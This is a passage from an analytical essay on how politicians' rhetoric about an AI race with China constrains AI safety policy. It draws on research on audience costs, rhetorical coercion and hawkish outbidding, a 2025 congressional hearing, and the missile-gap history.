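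In the figures from Levy and colleagues, a president who threatened force and then used it had 53 percent approval, about the same as the 51 percent for staying out. On average, then, respondents did not penalize belligerence, and nearly all of the 22-point loss looks like a penalty for inconsistency. This is a rough estimate, because the responses of people who like military action and people who hate it can offset each other in an average. Hawks mostly object to the broken word, while doves object to belligerence as much as to the broken word.

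The distinction matters for AI because only the inconsistency cost can discourage a leader from changing course. Voters who disliked talk of beating China lowered their opinion of the leader as soon as they heard it, and adopting a safety measure later might even win some of them back.

Voters may also care less about consistency for its own sake than these numbers suggest. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, question whether concern for the nation's reputation drives the punishment. In a Duck of Minerva piece about the study, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, one of them reports that people care more about whether the leader seems competent, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs. If that is right, a reversal on AI that looks well prepared should do a leader little political damage, while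 one that looks improvised, such as cancelling a signing ceremony three hours beforehand, could do a lot, whichever way the policy moves.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested whether Trump is an exception, given how often he changes position and how loyal his supporters are. Respondents read a story in which the president was Trump in some versions and Barack Obama in others. They punished the two men alike for empty threats, and Republicans were no more forgiving of Trump than Democrats were. Both presidents could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest, a justification that is very easy to give.

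In two large survey experiments on representative samples, Trager and Vavreck (2011, *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*) also found that a president's choice of words alone changes the size of the penalty for backing down. Unlike Tomz, they measured approval after a war as well, which is necessary to tell whether that penalty is large enough to make a leader prefer fighting. The equivalent for AI would be the political damage from refusing a safety measure and then having an accident that it might have prevented.

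None of these experiments concerned AI, and their results may not apply to it. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark used a dispute closer to the AI rivalry. A president threatens tariffs against China, Canada or an unnamed country, then either imposes them or backs down. They found differences between trade and security conflicts, so a penalty measured in a story about an invasion is a poor basis for predicting the penalty for a rule on testing software.

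### Why real examples are scarce

A survey question puts the broken promise directly in front of the respondent. In ordinary life people have to notice it among everything else in the news. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, make this objection to Tomz and then look for audience costs in international crises since 1945. They found hardly any, for reasons that include these:

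- Leaders avoid threats that would clearly commit them. They prefer to warn of unspecified consequences, which leaves room for retreat.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier statement.
- Voters do care about national honour, but they care about it whether or not the leader has made a threat.

Snyder and Borghard's clearest test was the Suez crisis of 1956, which combined an ultimatum with a show of force. They classify it as a case in which a democratic leader backed down and the public at home did not punish him for it. In the Iran hostage crisis the public did punish the president, but that alone doesn't show that people minded the empty threat rather than the policy. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few traces of audience costs came from countries where the public had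 wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

This weakens a strong version of the claim about AI. It suggests that Americans who want AI regulated will not turn against a president for regulating it, no matter how often that president has promised to win a race. The president would lose support for inconsistency mainly among people who disliked the new policy anyway.

Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises between 1875 and 1962. As Slantchev summarises the argument, leaders rarely create audience costs on purpose, opponents ignore them, and other factors explain the outcomes better. Trachtenberg wrote that in Britain's crisis with Russia in 1877 and 1878, when Benjamin Disraeli was prime minister, there was "no precise commitment that Disraeli could be blamed for not honoring" (quoted in the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs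 (Week 7)*). Most statements about the AI race make no precise commitment either.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders anticipate these costs. If breaking a clear promise would be very damaging, sensible leaders will either keep the promise or never make it, and historians will find few leaders who suffered the damage. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, report that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. They build the leader's foresight into a mathematical model of repeated crises and estimate how large each country's audience costs would have to be to explain how it actually behaved.

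Slantchev adds that the critics' own evidence helps the theory, because leaders who go to such lengths to stay vague must be afraid of something. He also cites leaders who failed to stay vague. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru kept his border negotiations with China secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The public outcry was so strong that his government refused the concessions China wanted, and the two countries went to war in 1962.

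Snyder and Borghard think the reply about foresight goes too far. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and anyone can look at what happened to them afterwards. Snyder and Borghard also offer a simpler reason for avoiding bluffs, which is that bluffing is bad policy.

The archives are unlikely to settle this. Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but not their confidence in case studies. A leader who was using the public in this way would probably not write it down, and may not have thought about it in those terms. Gartzke and Lupu think the theory's weakest point is its assumption that the public knows enough about foreign policy to notice a broken commitment.

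For AI, the dispute means that the small number of politicians punished for abandoning the race proves very little. Few would be punished if the audience cost were zero, or if it were so high that nobody dared to abandon the race. Evidence that a leader changed a policy because they expected punishment would be more useful. The Action Plan's loopholes, such as the word "unnecessarily", could reflect officials' fear of being held to a firm commitment, but they could also reflect routine legal drafting.

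### What would count as backing down

In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, the president says that American forces will help push out the attacker if the attack continues. Everyone can tell what would trigger the action, what the action is and whether it happened. "America will win the AI race" has none of these features, since it doesn't specify an action, a deadline or a demand that China could meet or refuse.

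A president who has talked of winning the AI race with China can sign an order on voluntary testing and announce that the race continues. Nobody can point to a moment when the president backed down, especially if winning means, as David Sacks says, that the world runs on American technology. Levy and colleagues suspect that similar ambiguity reduced the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict. Respondents may have heard the promise as "we will stay out *at this time*", so sending troops later did not flatly contradict it.

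Another problem is that research on audience costs mostly concerns threats made during a crisis, as Snyder and Borghard point out, rather than general commitments made well in advance. Almost everything politicians say about the AI race is of the second kind.

Narrower pledges fit the theory better. Ted Cruz's promise not to saddle developers with European-style regulations would be hard to reconcile with a vote for mandatory licensing. If a politician campaigned for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then voted against one, any opponent could likewise explain the reversal in a sentence. If audience costs exist anywhere in AI policy, they should exist for pledges like these.

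Two variants of the theory do not need a precise pledge. In one, Acharya and Grillo's *A Behavioral Foundation for Audience Costs*, voters judge results against what they had expected. Starting a confrontation raises expectations, so backing down disappoints people who would have been content had the leader never started. A promise to win a race plausibly does the same. Because the disappointment depends on the result, a safety measure that left the American lead intact would cause none. But voters would be disappointed if a Chinese company overtook the Americans six months after the president signed a safety rule. A cautious president might refuse the rule to avoid that risk, even if voters would barely notice the signing.

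In the other variant, Slantchev notes that a leader can shift public opinion while trying to build support for a tough stance. If the public becomes more belligerent, retreat becomes politically damaging for any leader, because people now oppose it. In the case of AI, years of speeches about China could persuade voters that losing the lead would be a disaster. The speeches would then bind a successor who had never spoken of a race as much as the president who gave them.

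An experiment could separate voters' dislike of a policy from a penalty for inconsistency. Researchers would describe to voters two politicians who adopt the same AI safety rule, one who had promised to win the race and one who had said nothing about it. Any difference in approval would be the penalty for inconsistency. If voters marked both down equally, they would be objecting to the rule itself.

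### Who is watching

The audience for AI policy may be smaller than the electorate. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* defines the audience as the people and groups who pay attention to an issue and can punish the government over it. When few people are paying attention, the audience consists of interest groups and a small, well-informed public. As an issue becomes more prominent, ordinary voters join, and they tend to care more about national honour.

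On this account, the audience for a technical rule about model testing is companies, donors, activists and specialist journalists. They can easily notice an inconsistency, but most of them want a particular policy and would forgive any inconsistency to get it. A summit with Xi Jinping has a much larger audience, so past race language should hurt a president more politically there than in a decision about testing rules, unless voters trust a leader with a tough reputation to make the deal.

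Audience costs also depend on whether a politician will seek office again. Snyder and Borghard note that a leader who is leaving office may not care about being caught in a bluff, and Trump cannot run for president again. Members of Congress who have repeated the same slogans still have to face voters, and so does anyone who hopes to succeed him.

### Candidates who change position

Research on "flip-flopping" may apply to AI better than research on military threats does. Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling, among others, have studied how voters react to candidates who change position on an issue. In such experiments, people usually rate a candidate who has switched significantly worse than one who has not. Evidence from real elections is harder to interpret, because politicians choose when to switch and tend to do it when it will help them.

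A politician who moves from "let the companies run" to "test the models first" is changing a policy position, as these candidates do. The politician has not given an adversary an ultimatum, so there is no point at which a threat must be carried out. Voters can judge the old and new positions as well as the change.

That lets us split a voter's reaction into two parts. Let *G* be how much more the voter likes the new position than the old one, which can be negative, and let *P* be the penalty for having switched. The voter's opinion of the politician changes by *G* − *P*. A voter who wanted safety rules all along likes the new position but dislikes the switch, while a voter who wanted speed dislikes both.

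These studies are still an imperfect fit for the AI race. Their candidates usually take recognisable positions, whereas a politician can support winning the race and safety testing at the same time. Many voters will not have known the politician's old position, so *P* is close to zero for them.

### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how the pieces combine. A president who has promised to win the AI race adopts a safety measure. Voters rate the president from 0 to 100. Forty percent of them cut their rating by 20 points, and the other 60 percent raise it by 10. The average change is

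0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 10 = −8 + 6 = −2.

The president loses 2 points on average, even though most voters liked the measure. If 30 percent oppose it and 70 percent favour it, the president gains 1 point on average (−6 + 7). With reactions of this size, the president breaks even when exactly a third of voters are opposed.

The earlier promise may account for only part of the loss in the first case. Suppose that opponents dislike the measure by 15 points, supporters like it by 15, and everyone deducts 5 for the switch, which gives the same −20 and +10. A president who had never talked about a race would avoid the 5-point penalty and gain 3 points on average instead of losing 2. In this example, the earlier talk of a race turns a popular measure into an unpopular one. If the president could halve the penalty by citing new information, he or she would gain half a point on average.

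Polls can help estimate how many people are on each side, but they are less helpful for estimating *P*. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost*, show that how voters reward and punish leaders need not follow directly from the policies those voters preferred beforehand. Someone can tell a pollster that AI companies should face safety tests and still think less of a president who requires the tests after promising not to.

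An average also weights every voter equally, although some voters have more influence on elections than others. If the 40 percent who object include most primary voters in the president's party, that party's members of Congress may refuse to support the measure even when the national average is clearly positive.

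## Rhetorical coercion: how opponents use a leader's own words

A leader faces an audience cost after breaking a promise. Rhetorical coercion works earlier, while people are still arguing about what to do. It silences an opponent, without changing the opponent's mind, by leaving no reply that the opponent's audience would accept. For example, a senator who wants to stop a safety rule might remind the president of a promise to win the race with China and ask how the rule would help. If the president has no answer that supporters would accept, the rule fails before voters can punish anyone.

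### The community trap

The idea of entrapment comes from the European Union's decision to admit formerly communist countries, which is still the standard example. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) sorts the member governments of the early 1990s into "drivers", who wanted to promise membership early, and "brakemen", who wanted to put it off. Of the 12 members at the time, only Britain, Denmark and Germany were drivers. Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland expected to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers. France feared that power would shift towards Germany.

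The drivers could not force the others to agree and did not buy them off. The eastern countries had little leverage either, because most of them did 40 to 65 percent of their trade with the Union, while its members did about 5 percent of theirs with the east. So the brakemen got their way at first. The agreements of December 1991 offered the eastern countries association, which mainly meant freer trade, and described membership as their goal, not the Union's. Yet in June 1993 the Union's leaders promised membership to associated countries that met its conditions, and in March 1998 they opened talks. Schimmelfennig argues that neither the costs nor the balance of power had changed enough to explain this.

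He argues that objecting in public had become embarrassing. Throughout the Cold War, western governments had described their Community as a home for all of democratic Europe, and they didn't have to act on this while the east was under communist rule. After 1989 the drivers, the eastern governments and the European Commission quoted those words back at them. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, said it was no good making "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposing trade concessions on Monday. France was still obstructing any commitment in Brussels, but in a treaty with Hungary it felt obliged to endorse that country's hopes of joining the Community. Hungary's prime minister then announced, "I have confidence in the French President's word."

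The brakemen had three ways to answer, and Schimmelfennig explains why none of them worked:

- **Reject the principle.** This would have meant disowning the values on which their own membership rested. They appealed to a competing value instead, warning that new members might get in the way of closer integration. That was awkward for Britain, which was suspected of hoping for exactly this result, but not for Germany or the Commission, which wanted both.
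- **Discredit the speaker.** Nobody could plausibly question the democratic record of Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa, the Czech and Polish presidents.
- **Deny that the principle applied.** The eastern countries were certainly not ready to join in the early 1990s. But the drivers were only asking for a promise of eventual membership, so this was no answer to them.

The drivers also asked for a little at a time. Each request was too small to be worth a public fight, and granting it made a later refusal look worse. Brakemen governments that no longer disputed enlargement instead haggled hard over minor trade concessions.

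Silence is hard to interpret as evidence. Schimmelfennig admits that he cannot show directly that worries about credibility caused the change, and that the main sign of silencing is often the absence of certain statements. The brakemen may also have stayed quiet because the early promises were symbolic and would not have to be met for years. He accepts that this made it easier for them to consent.

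The trap worked only if the governments had publicly endorsed a reasonably clear common standard, somebody exposed their inconsistency with it, and they cared about their standing with one another. They did not have to fear their voters, since Schimmelfennig notes that enlargement was unpopular and becoming more so, and that no government risked losing an election by opposing it. Race language could therefore bind an American politician even if voters never punish inconsistency, as long as colleagues or allies care about it.

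The trap fails where governments don't care about their standing. In the collection by Leuffen and colleagues, Thomas Risse points out that appeals to shared values did not sway Türkiye and Hungary when they delayed Sweden's entry into NATO. The two governments gave way only in exchange for concessions. Schimmelfennig adds in his reply that governments under strong pressure at home are harder to shame in Brussels.

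Washington meets some of these conditions. Leaders of both parties have publicly endorsed the race. But the Union had written criteria for membership, and nobody has written any for winning the AI race, so the standard is easier to evade. On the other hand, the drivers had to push reluctant governments into doing something new, while a politician who invokes the race against a safety rule usually only has to block it, which takes less pressure.

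### Frame, implication and reply

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson turned this kind of argument into a general model in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007). In their model, a claimant and a target argue in front of an audience. The claim consists of a frame, which describes what the issue is about ("we are in a race with China"), and an implication, which is the policy that supposedly follows ("so we must not require testing before release"). The target can accept or contest each part, which gives four possible replies. The examples below show how a president who wants testing might reply.

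| Frame | Implication | Example of a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | "You're right, we can't afford this rule." | The claimant gets the policy |
| Accept | Contest | "We are in a race, and testing will help us win it." | They argue about what the race requires |
| Contest | Accept | "This isn't about China, but the rule is badly drafted, so I'll drop it." | The claimant gets the policy for a different reason |
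| Contest | Contest | "This is about public safety, not China." | They argue about what the issue is |

A president who accepts both the frame and the implication may have changed his or her mind, or may have run out of replies. Only the second is coercion, and even then the acceptance may not last. Trump accepted both when he cancelled his signing ceremony, but only for 12 days.

The easiest reply is usually to accept the frame and contest the implication, because the president does not have to change what the audience believes. But this leaves the president on record as agreeing that there is a race, and the claimant can later draw another implication from it. Dropping the rule because of its drafting loses the policy but concedes less, since the president can return with a better draft. Contesting both the frame and the implication is the most ambitious reply, and it needs an audience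 that already has another way of thinking about AI, such as comparing it to medicines, which people expect to be tested before they are sold.

Rhetorical coercion succeeds when the target cannot sustain any reply that contests the implication. Even a clever reply fails if the audience won't accept it. The audience also limits the claimant, whose framing must draw on ideas people already hold.

Krebs and Jackson use the case of the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority in Israel. Israel has conscripted Druze men since 1956, but not its Muslim and Christian Arab citizens. Jewish leaders had long tied full citizenship to military service, partly to explain why other Arabs received less. Druze campaigners used that link to frame their claim: people who share the burden of defending the state have earned equal standing in it. The implication was that the government owed them the same treatment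 as Jews. The leaders could not reject the frame without disowning their own account of citizenship, and they could not deny that the Druze served. They conceded the principle in public, though they were slow to act on it. Other Arab citizens also asked for equality, arguing that a democracy owes it to everyone, but the leaders could readily reply that rights come with duties.

This comparison is helpful because the government and the audience were the same in both cases, and the main difference was in the available replies. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of those replies, though. The Druze were a small community with a reputation for loyalty, so it was also easier for the government to make concessions to them.

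Krebs and Jackson prefer coercion to persuasion as an explanation because it is easier to study. To show that persuasion happened, a researcher has to know what a politician believed before and after, and can't infer this from votes, since a politician may vote the same way whether persuaded or coerced. What politicians said in public, including which replies they tried, is on the record. Politicians also rarely argue to convert each other, and are usually addressing someone else.

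If a president abandons an AI safety rule after a senator invokes China, researchers can apply the model without knowing whether the president believed in the race all along. But they need to know this to claim that the president was trapped, because a sincere believer has given up nothing.

The obvious objection is that a skilled speaker can nearly always find a reply. Schimmelfennig lists several ways to escape: downplay the standard, reinterpret it, question whether it applies, or bring up a competing one. Researchers therefore risk circular reasoning if they conclude that no acceptable reply existed because the target gave in. Krebs and Jackson answer that speakers can't quickly invent new ideas and get an audience to accept them. Schimmelfennig answers that people who reinterpret their principles too freely begin to look cynical, and audiences then stop believing their replies.

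Both answers suit principles like democracy or equal service better than they suit a goal as vague as winning the AI race. To avoid arguing in a circle, a researcher would have to work out in advance which replies an audience accepts, for instance by watching politicians and witnesses try them.

### Four exchanges about safety and speed

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on June 25, 2025. The hearing's full title ended with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, opened it by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century". The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The hearing shows which replies people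 tend to use, but it cannot show a leader being trapped, because none of the witnesses could adopt or block a policy.

**LaHood on state laws.** Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, began his question about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws by reminding the witnesses of their own words: Mahnken's remark about not inhibiting ourselves and Beall's call for deregulation. He framed the issue as a competition that America has to win, and implied that a patchwork of state laws would get in the way. Mahnken said he would want to know more details. Beall granted that thousands of state bills would slow the country down, but said polls showed the public wanted federal guardrails, and that ideally Congress would pass these together with preemption.

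Beall then added that relative speed matters in a race, so the United States could also "slow China down and maintain that delta". This is the *c* in the earlier formula for the American lead. Although LaHood had quoted Beall accurately, Beall could still accept half of the implication and say that it came with a tradeoff.

Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, made the most direct case against safety rules. His frame was that "we have got to win", and his implication was that safety work might prevent that, because "safety and speed are conflicting values". Clark accepted the frame but contested the implication, saying, "So far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here." He argued that people buy cars because they have seat belts and airbags, so safety had enlarged the market for cars and would do the same for AI.

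Johnson answered that he wanted to believe this, and neither side silenced the other in the exchange. Johnson then asked Mahnken whether prioritising safety "to too great a degree" could reduce speed. The wording made it hard to disagree, and Mahnken said "Absolutely" twice. He also suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks, although by then Chinese regulators had been testing models before release for almost two years.

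People who only read about the exchange got a different impression. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* printed Johnson's question to Clark, followed by Mahnken's worry that America would "tie ourselves in knots". The article quoted Clark on the need for a federal framework but left out his point about seat belts. A reply can satisfy the people in the room without reaching the voters a politician has to worry about.

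**Khanna on mandatory testing.** Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, framed the issue around risk rather than China. His implication was that an outside party should have to verify some high-risk uses of AI. Clark did not dispute the frame, but said it was too early for the implication because experts first had to design tests they trusted. He also said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", though earlier that morning he had told Johnson there was no trade-off so far.

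The two statements can be reconciled, since voluntary tests may help sales while premature mandatory ones cause delay. But rhetorical coercion depends on pointing out this kind of apparent inconsistency, and nobody at the hearing did. When Khanna asked for a deadline, Clark gave him an answer he could quote later, saying it would be ideal to have standard national-security tests within a year, after which Congress could consider whether voluntary testing was enough. Almost a year later, Trump's order kept testing voluntary.

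**Moulton on an agreement with China.** Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the race to argue for cooperation. He said that America has to win, partly because it is hard to "regulate from behind", and implied that it should then seek something like a Geneva Convention to limit what adversaries do with AI at the extremes. Mahnken answered that the world was "so far from that". Pressed for a first step, he suggested that America lead its allies towards a democratic approach, so the proposed agreement with China became one among allies. Moulton's argument also has a weakness, because if America must be ahead before it negotiates, and must never put its lead at risk, the right moment to negotiate may never come.

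Moulton had earlier used Mahnken's words loosely. Mahnken had told another member that it would be a mistake "just to let the free market rule", citing a line about capitalists selling communists the noose to hang them with. He was evidently worried about what American companies sell to China. Moulton restated the remark as a concern about failing to regulate at all, and used it to support a balance between too little regulation and too much. Mahnken did not object, but Moulton had already turned to Clark, so Mahnken's silence is weak evidence that he agreed.

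The witnesses had a reply in all four exchanges, and no one at the hearing said that there was no race or that a race was the wrong way to think about AI. This would fit with the race frame having become too risky to reject. It would also fit with the setting, since the committee exists to deal with competition with China, invited witnesses who take that competition seriously, and gives each member only five minutes. A member who wants an answer on testing is unlikely to use that time to challenge the committee's focus on competition.

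### Beall's two races

Beall came closest to challenging the frame. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. One is the contest with China for economic, military and political advantage, which he wanted to win through "deregulation and acceleration", among other things. The other is the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time", because people could lose control of such a system whoever built it. He wanted a classified government programme to measure that risk, and a "narrow dialogue with China" if uncontrollable systems seemed close. He quickly added that he was not suggesting anyone send Beijing a Facebook friend request. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he warned more sharply that conflating the two races "invites catastrophe".

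In Krebs and Jackson's terms, Beall accepted the frame for most of AI and contested it for the most dangerous part. This position is attractive to a politician who has promised to beat China, because they can keep the promise in full and still support testing of superintelligence, or even talks about it.

The two races are hard to keep apart. The same companies train the models for both on the same chips, so a rule meant for one will affect the other. Beall himself blurred the distinction when he warned that it could be a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, "particularly a hostile Nation like the PRC", which brought a national rival back into the race against time. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, later described a "race for artificial superintelligence" between the United States and China and said the first to arrive would probably become the century's superpower. Torres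 put his questions to Clark, so Beall had no chance to separate the two races again.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, seemed more receptive. He began by saying that America could win if government would "just get out of the way". A few minutes later he asked Beall what red line China must not be allowed to cross. Beall named AI that can build its own successors, and said government had to get involved in testing at that point. Moran fully agreed. But Beall was describing a danger that such a system would pose in any country, while Moran had asked only about China. Moran may have been endorsing government testing of American models, or he may have taken the answer as another reason for America to win the race.

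### Counter-framing and its price

Beall's argument is an example of counter-framing, or answering an argument by redefining its terms. It falls between the rows of Krebs and Jackson's table, because the speaker keeps the word "race" but changes what the race is about. For a politician who has long talked about an AI race, this is the main way to avoid being bound by those words, since it requires no retraction. Speakers at the hearing used three other versions, each of which concedes something.

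**A race to safe AI.** Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said America should be building "safer AI". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the race one "for control and governance" as much as for speed. Clark (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that winning is "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" and that safety has to come with it.

Clark's version concedes a lot, because it makes winning a requirement. Moran reminded Clark that he had called winning the race one of the most important things, agreed, and asked what America most needed to do to win. He did not mention the part of Clark's sentence about safety. Clark listed electricity first, then computing power, and then the government's capacity to set standards and check safety. Asked next about AI that does AI research, he warned that America had to solve the safety problems "or else,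 you will lose the race". He had first presented safety as a second requirement, but was now presenting it as a means of winning. If a safety measure made America lose its lead, that argument would count against the measure.

This concession does not always bind a speaker for long. Anthropic had talked about winning the AI race, but its head joined the call for a slowdown about 15 months later.

The safety version can also bind policymakers to support more regulation. Krishnamoorthi said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe". This is a rule for action, much more precise than a promise to win, and anyone could quote it to him if he voted against a testing requirement.

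**A race to spread American technology.** Beall wanted the United States to sell its AI abroad before its allies had to choose "an unfriendly alternative". Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, warned that the Chinese company Zhipu meant to lock emerging markets into Chinese systems first. In this version of the race, as in David Sacks's definition of victory, the lead depends on who uses American products. The United States could therefore test AI at home without losing its lead, if foreign customers are willing to wait.

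This version of the race still has a rival and a need to win, but it measures winning by market share. Anyone can look up whether Chinese models are gaining customers in Brazil or Indonesia, so a politician who has defined winning this way will find it harder to explain away a loss. Opponents can also attack any rule that makes American products more expensive or delays them. Measuring by market share also raises an awkward question about export restrictions. Moolenaar asked whether keeping chips from China might hold back the spread of American AI elsewhere, and Clark answered that the US should deny computing power to China and sell it to others through secure American platforms.

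Clark's seat belt example presents rules as a source of trust. He later told Nunn that if government and industry agreed on standards for safety and reliability, foreign buyers would "choose to buy American off of that trust". This is the most direct answer to the charge that safety slows the country down, because it presents safety as a commercial advantage. The example supports rules even better than Clark suggested, since American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968 and manufacturers did not supply them through competition alone.

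A politician who defends safety rules on the ground that they win customers needs customers to want what the rules require. They would want some measures, such as checks that a model does not leak their data. But testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon protects people who will never buy the model, and customers may not pay extra for that. Nunn hinted at the problem in his reply when he asked that American AI also be "affordable, deployable, and effective". If buyers chose cheaper Chinese models with fewer safeguards, opponents could use the politician's own argument to demand fewer rules.

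All of these versions also depend on who is speaking. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, said everyone in the room was committed to the cause. She then brought up senior Anthropic staff's ties to the funder Open Philanthropy and to the Biden administration, and asked how the company handled conflicts of interest and made sure everybody was "on that same page". This was the brakemen's tactic of discrediting the speaker. Clark replied that Anthropic's simple goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

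This exchange came closer to coercion than any other that morning. A witness whose loyalty is in doubt can hardly answer that the race is the wrong frame. But Clark had given much the same answer in his opening statement, before anyone had questioned his motives, so Hinson may only have got him to repeat what he had come to say.

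## Hawkish outbidding: how politicians compete to be tougher on China

In hawkish outbidding, politicians compete to appear tougher than one another on a foreign rival. Unlike audience costs and rhetorical coercion, which depend on what a leader has already said, outbidding depends on what an opponent could say, so it can limit even politicians who have never promised to win an AI race. A senator who favours safety talks with China may keep quiet because a challenger would call the talks weak.

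### How the bidding works

Political scientists first described outbidding among ethnic parties. In *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued that a moderate party which bargains with another ethnic group invites a challenger to accuse it of selling out its own. The steps are much the same when the other side is a foreign country:

1. A politician describes the foreign rival as more dangerous than colleagues have done, or proposes harsher measures against it.
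2. Competitors have to respond. They can match the claim, exceed it, or argue that the threat is smaller.
3. Most of them match or exceed it. Playing down a threat takes longer to explain, and a politician who wrongly dismissed a danger looks worse than one who was needlessly alarmed.
4. People who still hold the moderate view stop defending it in public, so voters rarely hear it and it starts to sound eccentric.
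5. The next round of bidding starts from the harsher position.

Politicians may fail to stay moderate even if they would all prefer to, as a hypothetical example shows. Two candidates start with 50,000 votes each. If only one candidate sounds tough on China, that candidate takes 4,000 votes from the other. But any candidate who sounds tough also loses the votes of 1,000 supporters, who stay at home.

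| | Opponent stays moderate | Opponent sounds tough |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate stays moderate | 50,000 | 46,000 |
| Candidate sounds tough | 53,000 | 49,000 |

Whatever the opponent does, the candidate gets 3,000 more votes by sounding tough. The opponent faces the same choice, so both do it. They end up tied again, at 49,000 votes each, after making promises that neither wanted to make. If sounding tough kept 5,000 of a candidate's supporters at home instead of 1,000, neither candidate would do it.

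Outbidding requires that sounding tough carry little political risk. A speech or a bill that won't pass carries almost none, while a ban that hurts a large employer can carry a lot. Outbidding also requires a contested election or primary, because a politician with a safe seat has no rival to outbid. Finally, the threat must be hard for voters to check. Hardly anyone can judge for themselves how many months Chinese AI is behind, and some of the relevant evidence is secret.

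Tougher language doesn't prove outbidding, since politicians would also talk more harshly if China had become more dangerous and they had noticed. Better evidence would be politicians making claims that go beyond what they know, or keeping their doubts private.

### Blowback

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how claims like these can outlive their usefulness to the people who made them. Great powers often expand until they have exhausted themselves and united their enemies, and Snyder blames coalitions of groups, such as a navy, an army and the steel industry, that each gain from some part of the expansion. They support one another's projects and tell the public that the whole program is necessary for security. One standard argument is that a small loss abroad will set off a chain of larger ones.

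Snyder uses the term "blowback" for cases where such claims bind the leaders who spread them, or where the leaders come to believe them. Leaders may persuade themselves by repetition. Younger officials may grow up with the claims and take them for facts. Or leaders may know better but be unable to say so, because they would lose the supporters they had convinced. Only the last case is rhetorical entrapment, because leaders who believe the claims don't want a different policy.

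One of Snyder's cases is the early Cold War. Harry Truman's administration mostly cared about Europe, but to get money from Congress it described a worldwide struggle against communism. Republicans who cared more about Asia then asked why that struggle did not extend to China, and the administration had trouble answering.

Snyder expected democracies to correct themselves better than imperial Germany or Japan had, because open debate exposes weak claims and the voters who pay for a policy can remove the people behind it. His theory therefore predicts some blowback in Washington, but policymakers should still be able to escape it.

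### The missile gap

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that became an issue in the 1960 US presidential election. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have several hundred of these missiles within a few years. Analysts based these estimates on what Soviet factories might be able to build, because nobody had counted the missiles.

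John F. Kennedy had been warning about a missile gap since 1958. By 1960 he was competing for the Democratic nomination with Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force who had pressed the issue harder than anyone, and Lyndon Johnson, who had led Senate hearings on it. In a Senate speech that February, Kennedy treated the gap as something everyone accepted.

President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American spy planes had found no large missile deployment, but they had photographed only part of the country, and he would not reveal what they had seen. His vice president, Richard Nixon, was running for president on the administration's record and might have been expected to defend it. But Nixon also needed the support of Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, who wanted more military spending. In July 1960 the two men agreed on a statement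 that there must be "no price ceiling on America's security". Eisenhower was furious. He still held the more moderate position, but no presidential candidate was now defending it.

In February 1961, three months after the election, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House quickly denied that anyone had reached a conclusion. In September, intelligence analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had dozens of missiles.

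Kennedy went ahead with a large build-up anyway. In March 1961 he raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and asked for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles faster. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines.

Historians disagree about how much the campaign claims contributed to this. Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the size of the missile force resulted from political bargaining with Congress and the Air Force rather than any calculation of what the country needed, and that Kennedy's campaign made a small programme hard to defend. A story in David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) supports him. White House staff had concluded that 450 missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was requesting. When Kennedy asked why they were asking for 950, McNamara replied that it was the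 smallest number they could take to Congress "without getting murdered".

Christopher Preble, in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), puts more weight on what Kennedy wanted. Kennedy thought Eisenhower's defence budgets were too small in general, and the missile gap was only one of his arguments for larger ones. McNamara gave another explanation in 1967, saying the government had insured against the worst case because it did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would later build.

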